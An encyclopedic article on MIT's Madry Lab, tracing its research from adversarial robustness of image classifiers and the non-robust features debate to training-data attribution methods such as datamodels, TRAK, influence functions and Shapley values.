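# From adversarial robustness to training-data attribution at MIT's Madry Lab

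## Adversarial robustness, data attribution and the MIT lab that worked on both

The Madry Lab is a machine-learning research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by Aleksander Madry. From about 2017 the group worked mainly on adversarial robustness, which involves building image classifiers that still give the right answer after someone has tampered slightly with the image. From 2022 its main subject was data attribution, which traces a trained model's outputs back to its training examples.

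The two subjects have mostly separate literatures, but they are connected by the practical worry that a model can score well on a benchmark while its developers have no way to foresee where it will fail. In his doctoral thesis from the lab, *From Data, to Models, and Back*, Ilyas (2025) sets out to make machine learning "predictably reliable", meaning that developers know when a model will work, anticipate when it will fail, and understand why in both cases.

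### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical parameters. Training adjusts those parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels.

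An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The attacker can usually shift each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, often too little for a person to notice. The attacker computes how changing each pixel would affect the model's loss, shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this several times. An ordinary network that correctly classifies more than 90% of unaltered test photographs can drop to nearly zero under such an attack. Researchers therefore report ordinary accuracy alongside robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a fixed perturbation limit. Robust accuracy is provisional, since a better attack found later can only lower it.

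The lab made its name with a defence called adversarial training. This method runs an attack on each image to find, approximately, the version within the perturbation limit that has the highest loss. It then updates the network's parameters on that version, where ordinary training would use the original image. The search makes training take several times as much computing, and the resulting networks are usually somewhat less accurate on unmodified images.

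None of this explains why a classifier with excellent test results is so easy to fool. In the defence abstract for *From Data, to Models, and Back*, Ilyas uses adversarial examples as a case study in how poorly human intuition predicts how models operate. The lab attributed the vulnerability to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in the data but that a small perturbation can reverse. This explanation directed attention to the training set.

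### The attribution question

Data attribution can help explain why a model misclassifies a photograph. In 2024 four members of the lab taught a tutorial on the subject at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and their notes, *Data Attribution at Scale* (Ilyas, Georgiev and colleagues, 2024), are still a good introduction to the field. The chapter *Data attribution in the wild* considers a classifier that gets a picture of an aeroplane against a sunset wrong. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. The training images that an attribution method ranks as most important for this prediction suggest that the model associates sunsets with boats. The chapter presents this only as a hypothesis, which one might test by removing the sunset from the picture and seeing whether the prediction changes.

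The ranking comes from asking, counterfactually, what the model would have output without these training examples. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this question by writing $f_A(x;S)$ for the outcome of training a model on the set $S$ with learning algorithm $A$ and evaluating it on input $x$. The outcome can be, for example, the loss on $x$ or a measure of confidence in the correct class. Attribution is then the study of how $f_A(x;S')$ varies as $S'$ ranges over subsets of $S$. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines a data attribution method as any function that takes an example of interest and a training set and returns a score for each training example's importance to the model's output.

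The obvious way to answer the question is to delete the examples and train again. This is feasible for one suspicious group of images and a small network. Ranking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images this way, one at a time, takes 50,000 more training runs, and there are $2^{50{,}000}$ possible groups. Ilyas, Park and their co-authors had unusually fast code that trained a small network to 90% accuracy on half of CIFAR-10 in 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. A machine with eight of these processors could train 40,000 such networks a day. They trained 300,000 on half-size subsets, which would take one such machine about a week. However, CIFAR-10 is very small by present standards. When a single training run occupies a large cluster for weeks, even a few dozen repetitions are infeasible.

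Random seeds make the effect of one image even harder to measure. Training normally begins from random parameter values and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data yield different networks, which may disagree about $x$. Anyone who removes one image, retrains once and compares the outputs is therefore measuring the combined effect of the image and the new seed. Suppose the image shifts the average output by a hundredth of the standard deviation between seeds. It would take 80,000 runs with the image and 80,000 without it for the difference between the two averages to equal two standard errors.

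Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write down the resulting limit on any attribution method. Let $f$ be the true output after training on some modified dataset, which is random because of the seed, and let $\hat f$ be the method's prediction of it. The expected squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

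The first term is the gap between the prediction and the average output over seeds, which a better method can shrink. The second is the variance between seeds, which is the same for every method because the data doesn't explain it. In the usual setting, attribution can at best predict how a learning algorithm behaves on average. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that attribution applies to one particular model.

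### Leave-one-out and influence functions

Several data-attribution methods predate the lab's work, and its members built on all of them. The simplest is leave-one-out retraining. A training example's score is the model's output when trained on all the data, minus its output when trained without that example. This takes a lot of compute, the scores are noisy, and the method misses the influence of redundant examples. If two training images are near-copies and either is enough to produce a prediction, removing one changes nothing, so both score about zero even though removing both would reverse the prediction.

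Influence functions avoid the retraining. They come from robust statistics, the branch of statistics that studies how much an estimate depends on individual data points. Give every training example a weight that multiplies its loss, with 1 for an example that is present as normal and 0 for one that is absent. Leave-one-out retraining changes one weight from 1 to 0 and looks at the result. An influence function is the slope of the output at weight 1, from which one extrapolates in a straight line to 0. When the parameters $\theta^\star$ minimise the training loss, the score of training example $z_i$ for the output $f$ on an example $z$ has a closed form, which Park, Georgiev and their co-authors give as

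$$\tau(z)_i = \nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)^\top \; H^{-1} \; \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^\star)$$

The expression is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the gradient of the loss on $z_i$, the list of slopes of that loss with respect to each parameter. It represents how strongly, and in which direction, this one example pushes the parameters during training. An example the model already fits well has a small gradient, so it has little effect on them.

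The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. The inverse converts the pull into a movement of the parameters. They barely move in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, but they move a long way in directions where it is flat.

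The term on the left is the gradient of the output of interest, which converts a change in the parameters into a change in the output. A training example therefore scores highly when it still pushes the parameters to change, the rest of the data allow that change, and the change affects the output for $z$.

A very small case shows the arithmetic. Take the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, and let the "model" be a single parameter fitted to them by least squares, which makes it their mean, 10. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the number 30 is 10 − 30 = −20. Each of the five numbers contributes a curvature of 1, for a total of 5. The output is the parameter itself, so its gradient is 1. The product is 1 × 1/5 × (−20) = −4, and the influence function predicts that removing the 30 will lower the mean from 10 to 6. The true mean of the other four numbers is 5. (This calculation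 uses the total curvature, where the formula above has the average, so the scores there are larger by a factor of $n$. Their sign is that of removing an example; adding weight to it has the opposite effect.)

The error arises because removing an example also removes its share of the curvature, which a straight-line extrapolation leaves out. Cherian's reading-group slides, *Data Attribution*, give an exact leave-one-out formula for ordinary least squares, which divides the straight-line estimate by one minus the example's leverage, a measure of how much of the curvature it supplies. Here the leverage is 1/5, and −4 divided by 4/5 is −5, the right answer. As a dataset grows, the leverage of a typical example shrinks and the correction matters less.

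The method works very well for linear and logistic regression. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to modern machine learning in 2017, and the tutorial chapter *Scaling to deep learning* describes how well it worked there. Koh and Liang's estimates agreed closely with actual retraining on small networks, and on a linear model fitted to the last layer of a larger one. Later researchers found the estimates fragile on deep networks, with results that depended on a regularisation setting and generally got worse as networks became wider or deeper. In one especially damaging sanity check, the training data included both CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST handwritten digits, and existing methods often picked examples from one dataset as the most influential for a target from the other.

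The reasons lie in the assumptions behind the formula. The loss of a deep network is not convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), so its Hessian may have no usable inverse. The derivation also assumes that the loss is at a minimum, but developers usually stop training well before that. A network with ten million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{14}$ entries, so practical methods have to approximate it. In the tutorial's tests on CIFAR-10 networks, the influence-function estimate's predictions had only a very low rank correlation with the outputs of networks retrained on random subsets, a measure the tutorial calls the linear datamodeling score.

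### Shapley values and the subsampled estimate

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. As a University of Waterloo lecture sets out, each training example can be a player and the model's accuracy the payoff. Write $V(T)$ for the payoff from training on a subset $T$ with $t$ members. The Shapley value of example $i$ is then

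$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq S\setminus\{i\}}\frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!}{n!}\,\big[V(T\cup\{i\})-V(T)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what example $i$ adds to a subset that lacks it. The fraction weights the subsets so that every size from 0 to $n-1$ counts equally, regardless of how many subsets have that size.

The formula follows from three fairness requirements that Cherian lists: an example that never changes the payoff gets nothing, two examples that always contribute equally get equal shares, and when the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each example's share is the sum of its shares in the two. These requirements determine the formula up to a constant factor, which is usually chosen so that the shares sum to the whole gain from training. The Shapley value also gives credit to redundant examples, which leave-one-out does not. In a game from the Waterloo lecture, player 1 alone, player 2 alone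 and the two together all earn a payoff of 1. Removing either player from the pair doesn't change the payoff, so leave-one-out gives both zero, while the Shapley value gives each a half.

This has two drawbacks. The sum runs over $2^{n-1}$ subsets, each of which requires a trained model, so in practice only a sample of them is used. And because very small subsets count as much as large ones, much of an example's value can come from its usefulness to a model trained on little else. The value is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the example were removed from a full training set, though it may be a fair basis for payment.

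Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang proposed a simpler scheme in 2020. They train many models, each on a random subset containing a fixed share of the data. To estimate how a training example affects a test input, they take the fraction of models trained with the example that classify the input correctly, and subtract the corresponding fraction for models trained without it. This takes less computation than leave-one-out retraining because every model helps estimate the effects of all the training examples on any number of test inputs, whereas a leave-one-out run measures the effect of only one training example. Averaging over many models also averages over random seeds.

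The estimate is still quite noisy, because two models that differ in whether they were trained on one image also differ in thousands of others. Park, Georgiev and their co-authors count it, along with sampled Shapley values, among the methods that attribute predictions more accurately but need thousands or tens of thousands of trained models. Datamodels, the lab's first contribution, belong in the same group. They also start from random subsets, but estimate the effects of all the training examples jointly, by regression. The alternative when the lab took up the subject was influence functions and their relatives, which need only one or a few trained models but are unreliable on deep networks.

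### Predicting, corroborating and dividing credit

"Attribution" also has meanings that have little to do with retraining. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two separate fields use the word for entirely different techniques, generating citations for a model's statements and tracing outputs to training data. The 2024 tutorial divides the subject by purpose into corroborative, game-theoretic and predictive attribution.

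When a language model answers a question about the maximum dose of a drug, corroborative attribution finds a document that supports the answer. The document could be a pharmacology handbook, and it need not be in the training data, because the aim is to let a reader check the claim. The tutorial *Data attribution in the wild* notes that a corroborative score can be the distance between a training example and the test input, with no reference to the model.

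Game-theoretic attribution divides credit for a model's performance into shares, such as the share each publisher in the training set might deserve. These scores are correct if they satisfy the fairness requirements that define them.

Predictive attribution scores should make it possible to work out what the model would have answered about the dose if certain documents had been missing, even documents that don't mention the drug. Ilyas and Engstrom define a predictive attribution as an explicit function that is fast to compute and approximates the result of training on a changed dataset and then measuring the model. Anyone with enough computing power can check such a function by training on the changed dataset and comparing the results. A list of influential examples can look plausible and still fail this test. Park, Georgiev and their co-authors observe that in image classification, two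 pictures may resemble each other without one having a corresponding influence on how a model treats the other.

The same attribution scores can serve more than one purpose. For instance, one can add up Shapley values and test the total as a prediction. But a method that does well on one standard may do badly on another. Worledge, Shen and their co-authors argue that some applications, such as medical question answering and drafting legal documents, need both supporting sources and an account of the training data. The Madry Lab has worked almost entirely on predictive attribution.

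### The researchers

Most of the attribution work came from a small group of doctoral students who published together. Andrew Ilyas, Sung Min (Sam) Park, Logan Engstrom and Guillaume Leclerc wrote *Datamodels* with Madry. Kristian Georgiev joined Park, Ilyas, Leclerc and Madry to write *TRAK*, which describes a method designed to reach comparable accuracy with only a handful of trained models. Ilyas, Georgiev, Engstrom and Park taught the 2024 tutorial. Harshay Shah worked on comparing learning algorithms by how they use the same training data. Benjamin Cohen-Wang worked on attributing a language model's statements to the text in its context, and Saachi Jain worked on finding training examples that harm a model's performance on particular groups. Khaddaj's *How Data Drives ML Models Performance*, another thesis that Madry supervised, studies the effect of data on models more broadly.

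Several of them have since finished or moved on. Park's thesis, *Machine Learning through the Lens of Data* (2024), is entirely about predictive data attribution. Ilyas, supervised by Madry and Constantinos Daskalakis, submitted his in February 2025. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk introduced him in *Adversarial Examples and Data Modelling* (2024) as about to become a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. *MAGIC* (2025) lists him in Stanford's statistics department and Engstrom still at MIT, and notes that both did the work at MIT. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Leclerc as one of many authors on OpenAI's 2024 report on the safety of its o1 model.

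Madry received his doctorate from MIT in 2011. According to his MIT page, he then spent a year at Microsoft Research and taught at EPFL in Lausanne until early 2015, before joining the MIT faculty. He has been away from MIT for much of the time in which his students developed data attribution. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023 and led Preparedness, the team that evaluates catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models, including cyberattacks and biological threats. OpenAI moved him to a role focused on AI reasoning in mid-2024, and he left in May 2026.

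After five months away from OpenAI, Madry announced on 19 October 2026 that his departure had become "more of a sabbatical" and that he was returning to the company, where he would work with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the safety problems of increasingly capable AI. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reproduces his post. He remains on leave from his professorship at MIT.

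## 2017 to 2021: robustness research leads to questions about training data

Early defences against adversarial examples mostly countered particular attacks, and many of them failed once researchers tried stronger ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started instead from the guarantee they wanted. They fixed a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted perturbations, such as all changes of at most 8 steps to each pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and looked for network parameters $\theta$ that solve

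$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training. If the loss stays low for every permitted $\delta$, no method of attack can succeed within the limit.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The loss is a very irregular function of the pixels, so an attack that climbs it step by step, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), might stop at a low peak and miss a much higher one. The group tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different peaks, but the peaks were all about the same height. The group conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. The experiment covered only a few images and networks, and it does not rule out rare,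 much higher peaks.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images, 56.1% under a single-step attack, and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, the strongest attack tried. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory", but they wrote that secure neural networks were within reach, and they published their models and challenged others to break them. They expected larger networks to help, because small ones trained against a strong attack sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

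The same large network reached 95.2% accuracy on unmodified images after ordinary training, so training for robustness had lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. The lab next asked whether better training could avoid that drop.

### The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training improves ordinary accuracy when there are few training examples, particularly on handwritten digits. This might be expected, since adversarial training shows the network many harmless variations of each picture. But the benefit shrank as they added data, and eventually the robust models became less accurate than the ordinary ones, so a shortage of data couldn't fully explain their lower accuracy.

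They built an artificial classification task in which they could prove the conflict. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of one weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that maximises accuracy will rely on this average. But an attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can turn each mean of $0.03y$ into $-0.03y$, and the sign of the average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't flip the sign of $x_1$, which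 is either $+1$ or $-1$, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ against an attacker who can move each feature by $2\eta$. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy has at most 76%.

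The 99% classifier illustrates the reason. After the attack, an input's weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. In 95% of cases $x_1$ still gives the true label, so the input is indistinguishable from an ordinary member of the opposite class whose $x_1$ is wrong. Such members make up 5% of the ordinary data, and a classifier that errs on only 1% of the ordinary data can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It gets the matching attacked inputs right only when it makes those errors, so it can correctly classify at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all attacked inputs.

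The conflict between accuracy and robustness is a property of the data distribution, so more training data would not remove it. People seem to be a counterexample, since they recognise pictures accurately and small perturbations don't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists for some task, ordinary training may not find it.

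*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) provided further evidence from outside the lab. It compared 18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and found that smaller perturbations were generally enough to make the more accurate ones fail. Because the classifiers also differed in design, this correlation doesn't show that accuracy itself was the cause. The lab later qualified its own result by describing a similar task in which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier, but adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

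A smaller experiment in the 2018 paper foreshadowed the group's later work on training data. The group trained ordinary linear classifiers on handwritten digits, using only the features that correlated fairly well with the label. Restricting the features made the classifiers robust without adversarial training. As the group added weaker features back, the classifiers became more accurate but less robust.

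### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea on photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They proposed that adversarial examples arise because models use patterns that really predict the label. Many researchers at the time thought these examples were aberrations, caused by the huge number of pixels in an image or by accidents of a finite training set.

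A feature, in this paper, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every image:

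$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. In the artificial task above, the attack reduces the usefulness of $x_1$ from 0.90 to 0.84. It changes the usefulness of the rescaled average of the weak features from about 0.95 to about −0.95. Ordinary training rewards only correlation with the label, so nothing in it favors $x_1$.

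Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks as filters to construct two kinds of dataset, because nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones.

### A dataset that makes ordinary training robust

They first trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. Its last layer computes class scores from internal activations, which they treated as the features the network uses. For each training image $x$, they then picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until its activations nearly matched those of $x$. They stored the adjusted image with the label of $x$.

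The starting image is chosen at random, so it has no connection with the label. Anything the robust network does not use should stay roughly as it was in that image. The new dataset should therefore contain the robust network's features and little else that predicts the class. As a control, the group repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

They then trained new networks on these datasets in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), so these figures can't be compared with the 2017 ones.

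| Training | Unmodified images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third row shows the main result. A network trained without adversarial examples resisted about half of the weaker attacks because its training images had been filtered. It was still far less robust than the adversarially trained network. Part of this gap came from the difference between filtered and natural images, since the network's accuracy under attack at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ reached 62.49% on test images passed through the same filter.

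Ilyas and colleagues repeated the test with networks of other designs and got the same results, which makes it unlikely that the images carried the robust network's parameters over to the new one.

### Images that look mislabelled

In the other experiment, the group trained an ordinary classifier and chose a wrong target class for each training image. They then added a small perturbation, with a length of at most 0.5, that made the classifier assign the image to the target class, and stored the perturbed image with the target as its label. To a person, the resulting images look like normal photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat".

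They chose the target class in two ways. In the random version, every class is equally likely, so what a person can see in the picture has almost nothing to do with the label. In the deterministic version, the target is always the next class on the list, so the visible content predicts the label perfectly. But a network that learned to call dogs by the next class's name would fail on a correctly labelled test set.

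After training on these images and labels, new networks reached the following accuracies on the original, correctly labeled test set. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
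| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 is 10% accurate. The networks had learned to recognise ordinary dogs by training on pictures in which a person would see no dog, but which had been perturbed to make another network classify them as dogs.

The deterministic version rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. When Ilyas and colleagues shifted the test labels by one class to match the false rule, the network scored only 16.2%, so it had mostly learned from the perturbations even though it could have learned from the visible content. They also built a version of the dataset with an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change under small perturbations. Without predictive perturbations to learn from, networks trained on that version learned the false rule, scoring 65.5% on the shifted labels and 5.8% on the true ones.

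### Why this puts part of the vulnerability in the data

The networks in this experiment learned something from adversarial perturbations that worked on new photographs. They could not have done so if the perturbations exploited only quirks of one network or one training sample. The perturbations therefore contain patterns that occur in natural images of the target class, and a classifier that uses them is doing what its training rewards. The filtered dataset supports the same conclusion, because removing many of these patterns from the images made ordinary training produce a more robust network.

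Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, which also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on perturbed images made with a sixth classifier. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by that classifier's adversarial examples.

The lab's researchers worked out one case mathematically. Two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier takes the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a large weight to directions in which the data vary little, even if the class means differ only slightly along them. The classifier is vulnerable because a step along such a direction can be tiny in pixel terms but large compared with the natural spread of the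 data. Adversarial training makes the learned variance more even across directions, so the classifier relies less on these directions even though they help it on ordinary data.

The paper describes adversarial vulnerability as a human-centred phenomenon because people choose the attacker's measure of distance, based on what people find hard to see. It also warns that if a classifier relies on patterns people can't perceive, an explanation that makes sense to people will leave out part of what the classifier is doing.

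### The dispute over the 2019 paper

Three months after the paper appeared, the online journal Distill published a set of comments on it, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, introduced by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019). The MIT group replied to each comment. In their general reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) thanked the commenters for replicating and extending the experiments.

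The most direct challenge was to the title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and that teach a new network nothing useful about natural images. These are bugs in the sense Ilyas and colleagues used. They acknowledged in a footnote to their paper that vulnerability may have other causes as well. They held that models will remain vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and training doesn't discourage their use. That claim seems right, but it is weaker than the title.

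Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations were as free of visible content as the group assumed. A perturbation towards "dog" might add a trace of a robust dog feature, and with random targets even a trace would help predict the target label. Goh found that a network could gain a little accuracy from such traces. This doesn't undermine the deterministic version, because the robust features there still mostly indicate the original class, and any network that relies on them will do badly.

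Another comment by Goh, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), showed a gap in the definitions. Adding a useless quantity that an attacker can easily change to a robust feature that predicts the label produces a new feature. This feature still correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse the correlation, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though everything informative about it is robust. The MIT group agreed that their definitions allow this. They pointed out that such features can't explain their experimental results, because perturbing the useless part would have taught the new networks nothing that works on real images.

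Others thought the result was less novel than it looked. Researchers who study distribution shift, where a model is given data unlike its training data, already held that models fail because they rely on superficial correlations, of which non-robust features are a special case. This view persists in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), which attributes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to reliance on shortcut correlations specific to one environment. The paper proposes that models should favour the causes of a label over features that merely correlate with it.

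The philosophy paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that the features really are predictive. It also reports an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. They did much better than chance on most of the images, so some adversarial patterns are easier for people to understand than the word "incomprehensible" in the MIT abstract implies.

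The most substantial later objection is about what "useful" should mean. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that it predicts a label. Such a mark is useful for classification but contains no information about dogs. They argue that a real feature should also help models that learn in other ways. They tested three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same picture as related; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise.

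They trained networks with each method on robust and non-robust datasets, then fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned. Each dataset's score was the classifier's accuracy divided by that of a network trained on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust dataset scored 0.645 with ordinary labelled training, 0.141 with a diffusion model and 0.074 with contrastive learning. The robust dataset scored 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775, respectively. Adversarial examples also transferred well between classifiers of different designs but poorly between learning methods.

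This is strong evidence that non-robust features depend on the training objective. It doesn't overturn the 2019 experiments, which used classifiers trained on labels and defined usefulness as correlation with the label. The two results are consistent if the patterns are in the images but only some kinds of training pick them up. Adversarial vulnerability would then depend on both the data and the learning algorithm.

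Li and colleagues also tested the filtered dataset with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that often finds failures PGD misses. At a perturbation length of 0.5, ordinarily trained networks had a robust accuracy of 18.9%, not far below the 21.85% in the 2019 paper. When the attack could instead change each pixel value by up to 4 steps, their robust accuracy was about 12%, and networks trained by contrastive learning had almost no robustness. Li and colleagues concluded that changing the data alone is not enough. The 2019 figures suggest much the same, since adversarial training on the original images gave more than three times the robust accuracy at the same perturbation length.

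No explanation of adversarial examples is generally accepted. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, the tendency of networks to store more features than they have dimensions. This would make the cause a property of the model rather than of its training data.

### Why the lab turned to data attribution

The group's interests had widened before 2022. Tsipras's doctoral thesis, *Learning Through the Lens of Robustness* (2021), supervised by Madry, begins with small worst-case perturbations. It then covers ways of steering a model towards features that still work in new environments, and a method for directly rewriting a model's prediction rules. Ilyas had written an earlier MIT thesis, *On practical robustness of machine learning systems* (2019).

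Madry gave his reasons for studying data when he presented the datamodels work of Ilyas and colleagues at an online workshop in March 2022. His slides, under the heading "Data Matters (a Lot)", show two ways in which training data can harm a model. One is data poisoning, where someone tampers with the training set. He calls the other "opportunistic" learning, and his example is a system for diagnosing disease from chest X-rays. It did suspiciously well in testing because it had learned to look for pen marks that radiologists had left on the images, and it would have done much worse on X-rays without them. Madry then asked whether one can analyse data as models use it.

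Like non-robust features, the pen marks predict the label in the available data, so training rewards their use and ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The difference is that a person can see the marks once someone points them out.

Madry's students describe their motives in similar terms. Park opens his thesis with two practical problems, debugging a model's behaviour and selecting good training data, and argues that both require relating a model's outputs to its data. Ilyas wants scalable ways to anticipate how models will behave. He moves from his case study of adversarial examples to the effect of training data on predictions in the abstract of a seminar at the University of Waterloo.

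That order suggests that the 2019 paper led directly to data attribution, which is plausible. If a model fails because of predictive patterns that people can't see, inspecting the images won't reveal them, and researchers need a method that measures which training examples the model depends on. But this link is partly an inference. Ilyas wrote the abstract after most of the work was done, when he had reason to present it as a single programme. In these talks and abstracts, neither Madry nor his students give slow progress on robust accuracy, or its trade-off with ordinary accuracy, as a reason for the move.

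### Fast training code

Attribution by retraining also required faster code. *FFCV* (Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues, 2023) describes the software library that the lab wrote for this purpose. All five people who wrote the datamodels paper worked on the library, as did Hadi Salman, another of Madry's students. It was in use well before the 2023 paper came out. In slides from March 2022, Madry refers readers to its website for how to train about half a million classifiers.

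The work started from measurements on a rented machine with eight A100 graphics processors. Reading all of ImageNet from memory took 75 seconds, but reading, decoding, cropping and flipping the images took 1,200 seconds. Adding training hardly changed the total, so the graphics processors were idle most of the time because images were not loading fast enough. With perfect data loading, training could have been up to 30 times faster.

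FFCV stores the whole dataset in one file, arranged for reading in large blocks. It compiles the image-processing steps into machine code before training starts, and prepares the next images while the graphics processors work on the current ones. It doesn't change the learning algorithm. Using FFCV and some known shortcuts for training on ImageNet, Leclerc and colleagues trained a standard network to 75% accuracy in 20 minutes on one machine.

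Two of its other properties especially suit data attribution. The file includes an index of every example, so a program can train on any chosen subset without copying the dataset. Eight small networks can also train at once, one on each processor, without slowing one another down, because they can share one copy of the data in memory. Leclerc and colleagues present the second property as useful for comparing training settings and estimating how much results vary between runs, but it is also needed to train thousands of networks on thousands of random subsets.

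Even with fast training, this was impractical for large models. Training 100,000 ImageNet networks at 20 minutes each would occupy one machine for nearly four years. CIFAR-10 networks train in seconds, so they were a much better place to begin.

### Robustness work after 2022

The lab remained interested in robustness when it took up attribution. The workshop page for Madry's March 2022 talk on the work of Ilyas and colleagues lists "robustness" as a keyword, next to influence functions. When Ilyas and colleagues presented datamodels at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year, the first use they showed was finding "brittle" predictions. They meant predictions that changed after the removal of a few training images, whereas in the robustness papers a brittle prediction was one that changed after a small alteration to the input.

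Other members combined the two subjects. Salman's doctoral thesis (2023) includes a method that uses data to study transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on one dataset to a new task. The method can uncover harmful biases that the adapted model inherited from its original training data. In the same year, Salman, Khaddaj, Leclerc, Ilyas and Madry used adversarial perturbations to protect photographs in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, making small changes to the photographs so that image-generating models could no longer edit them convincingly.

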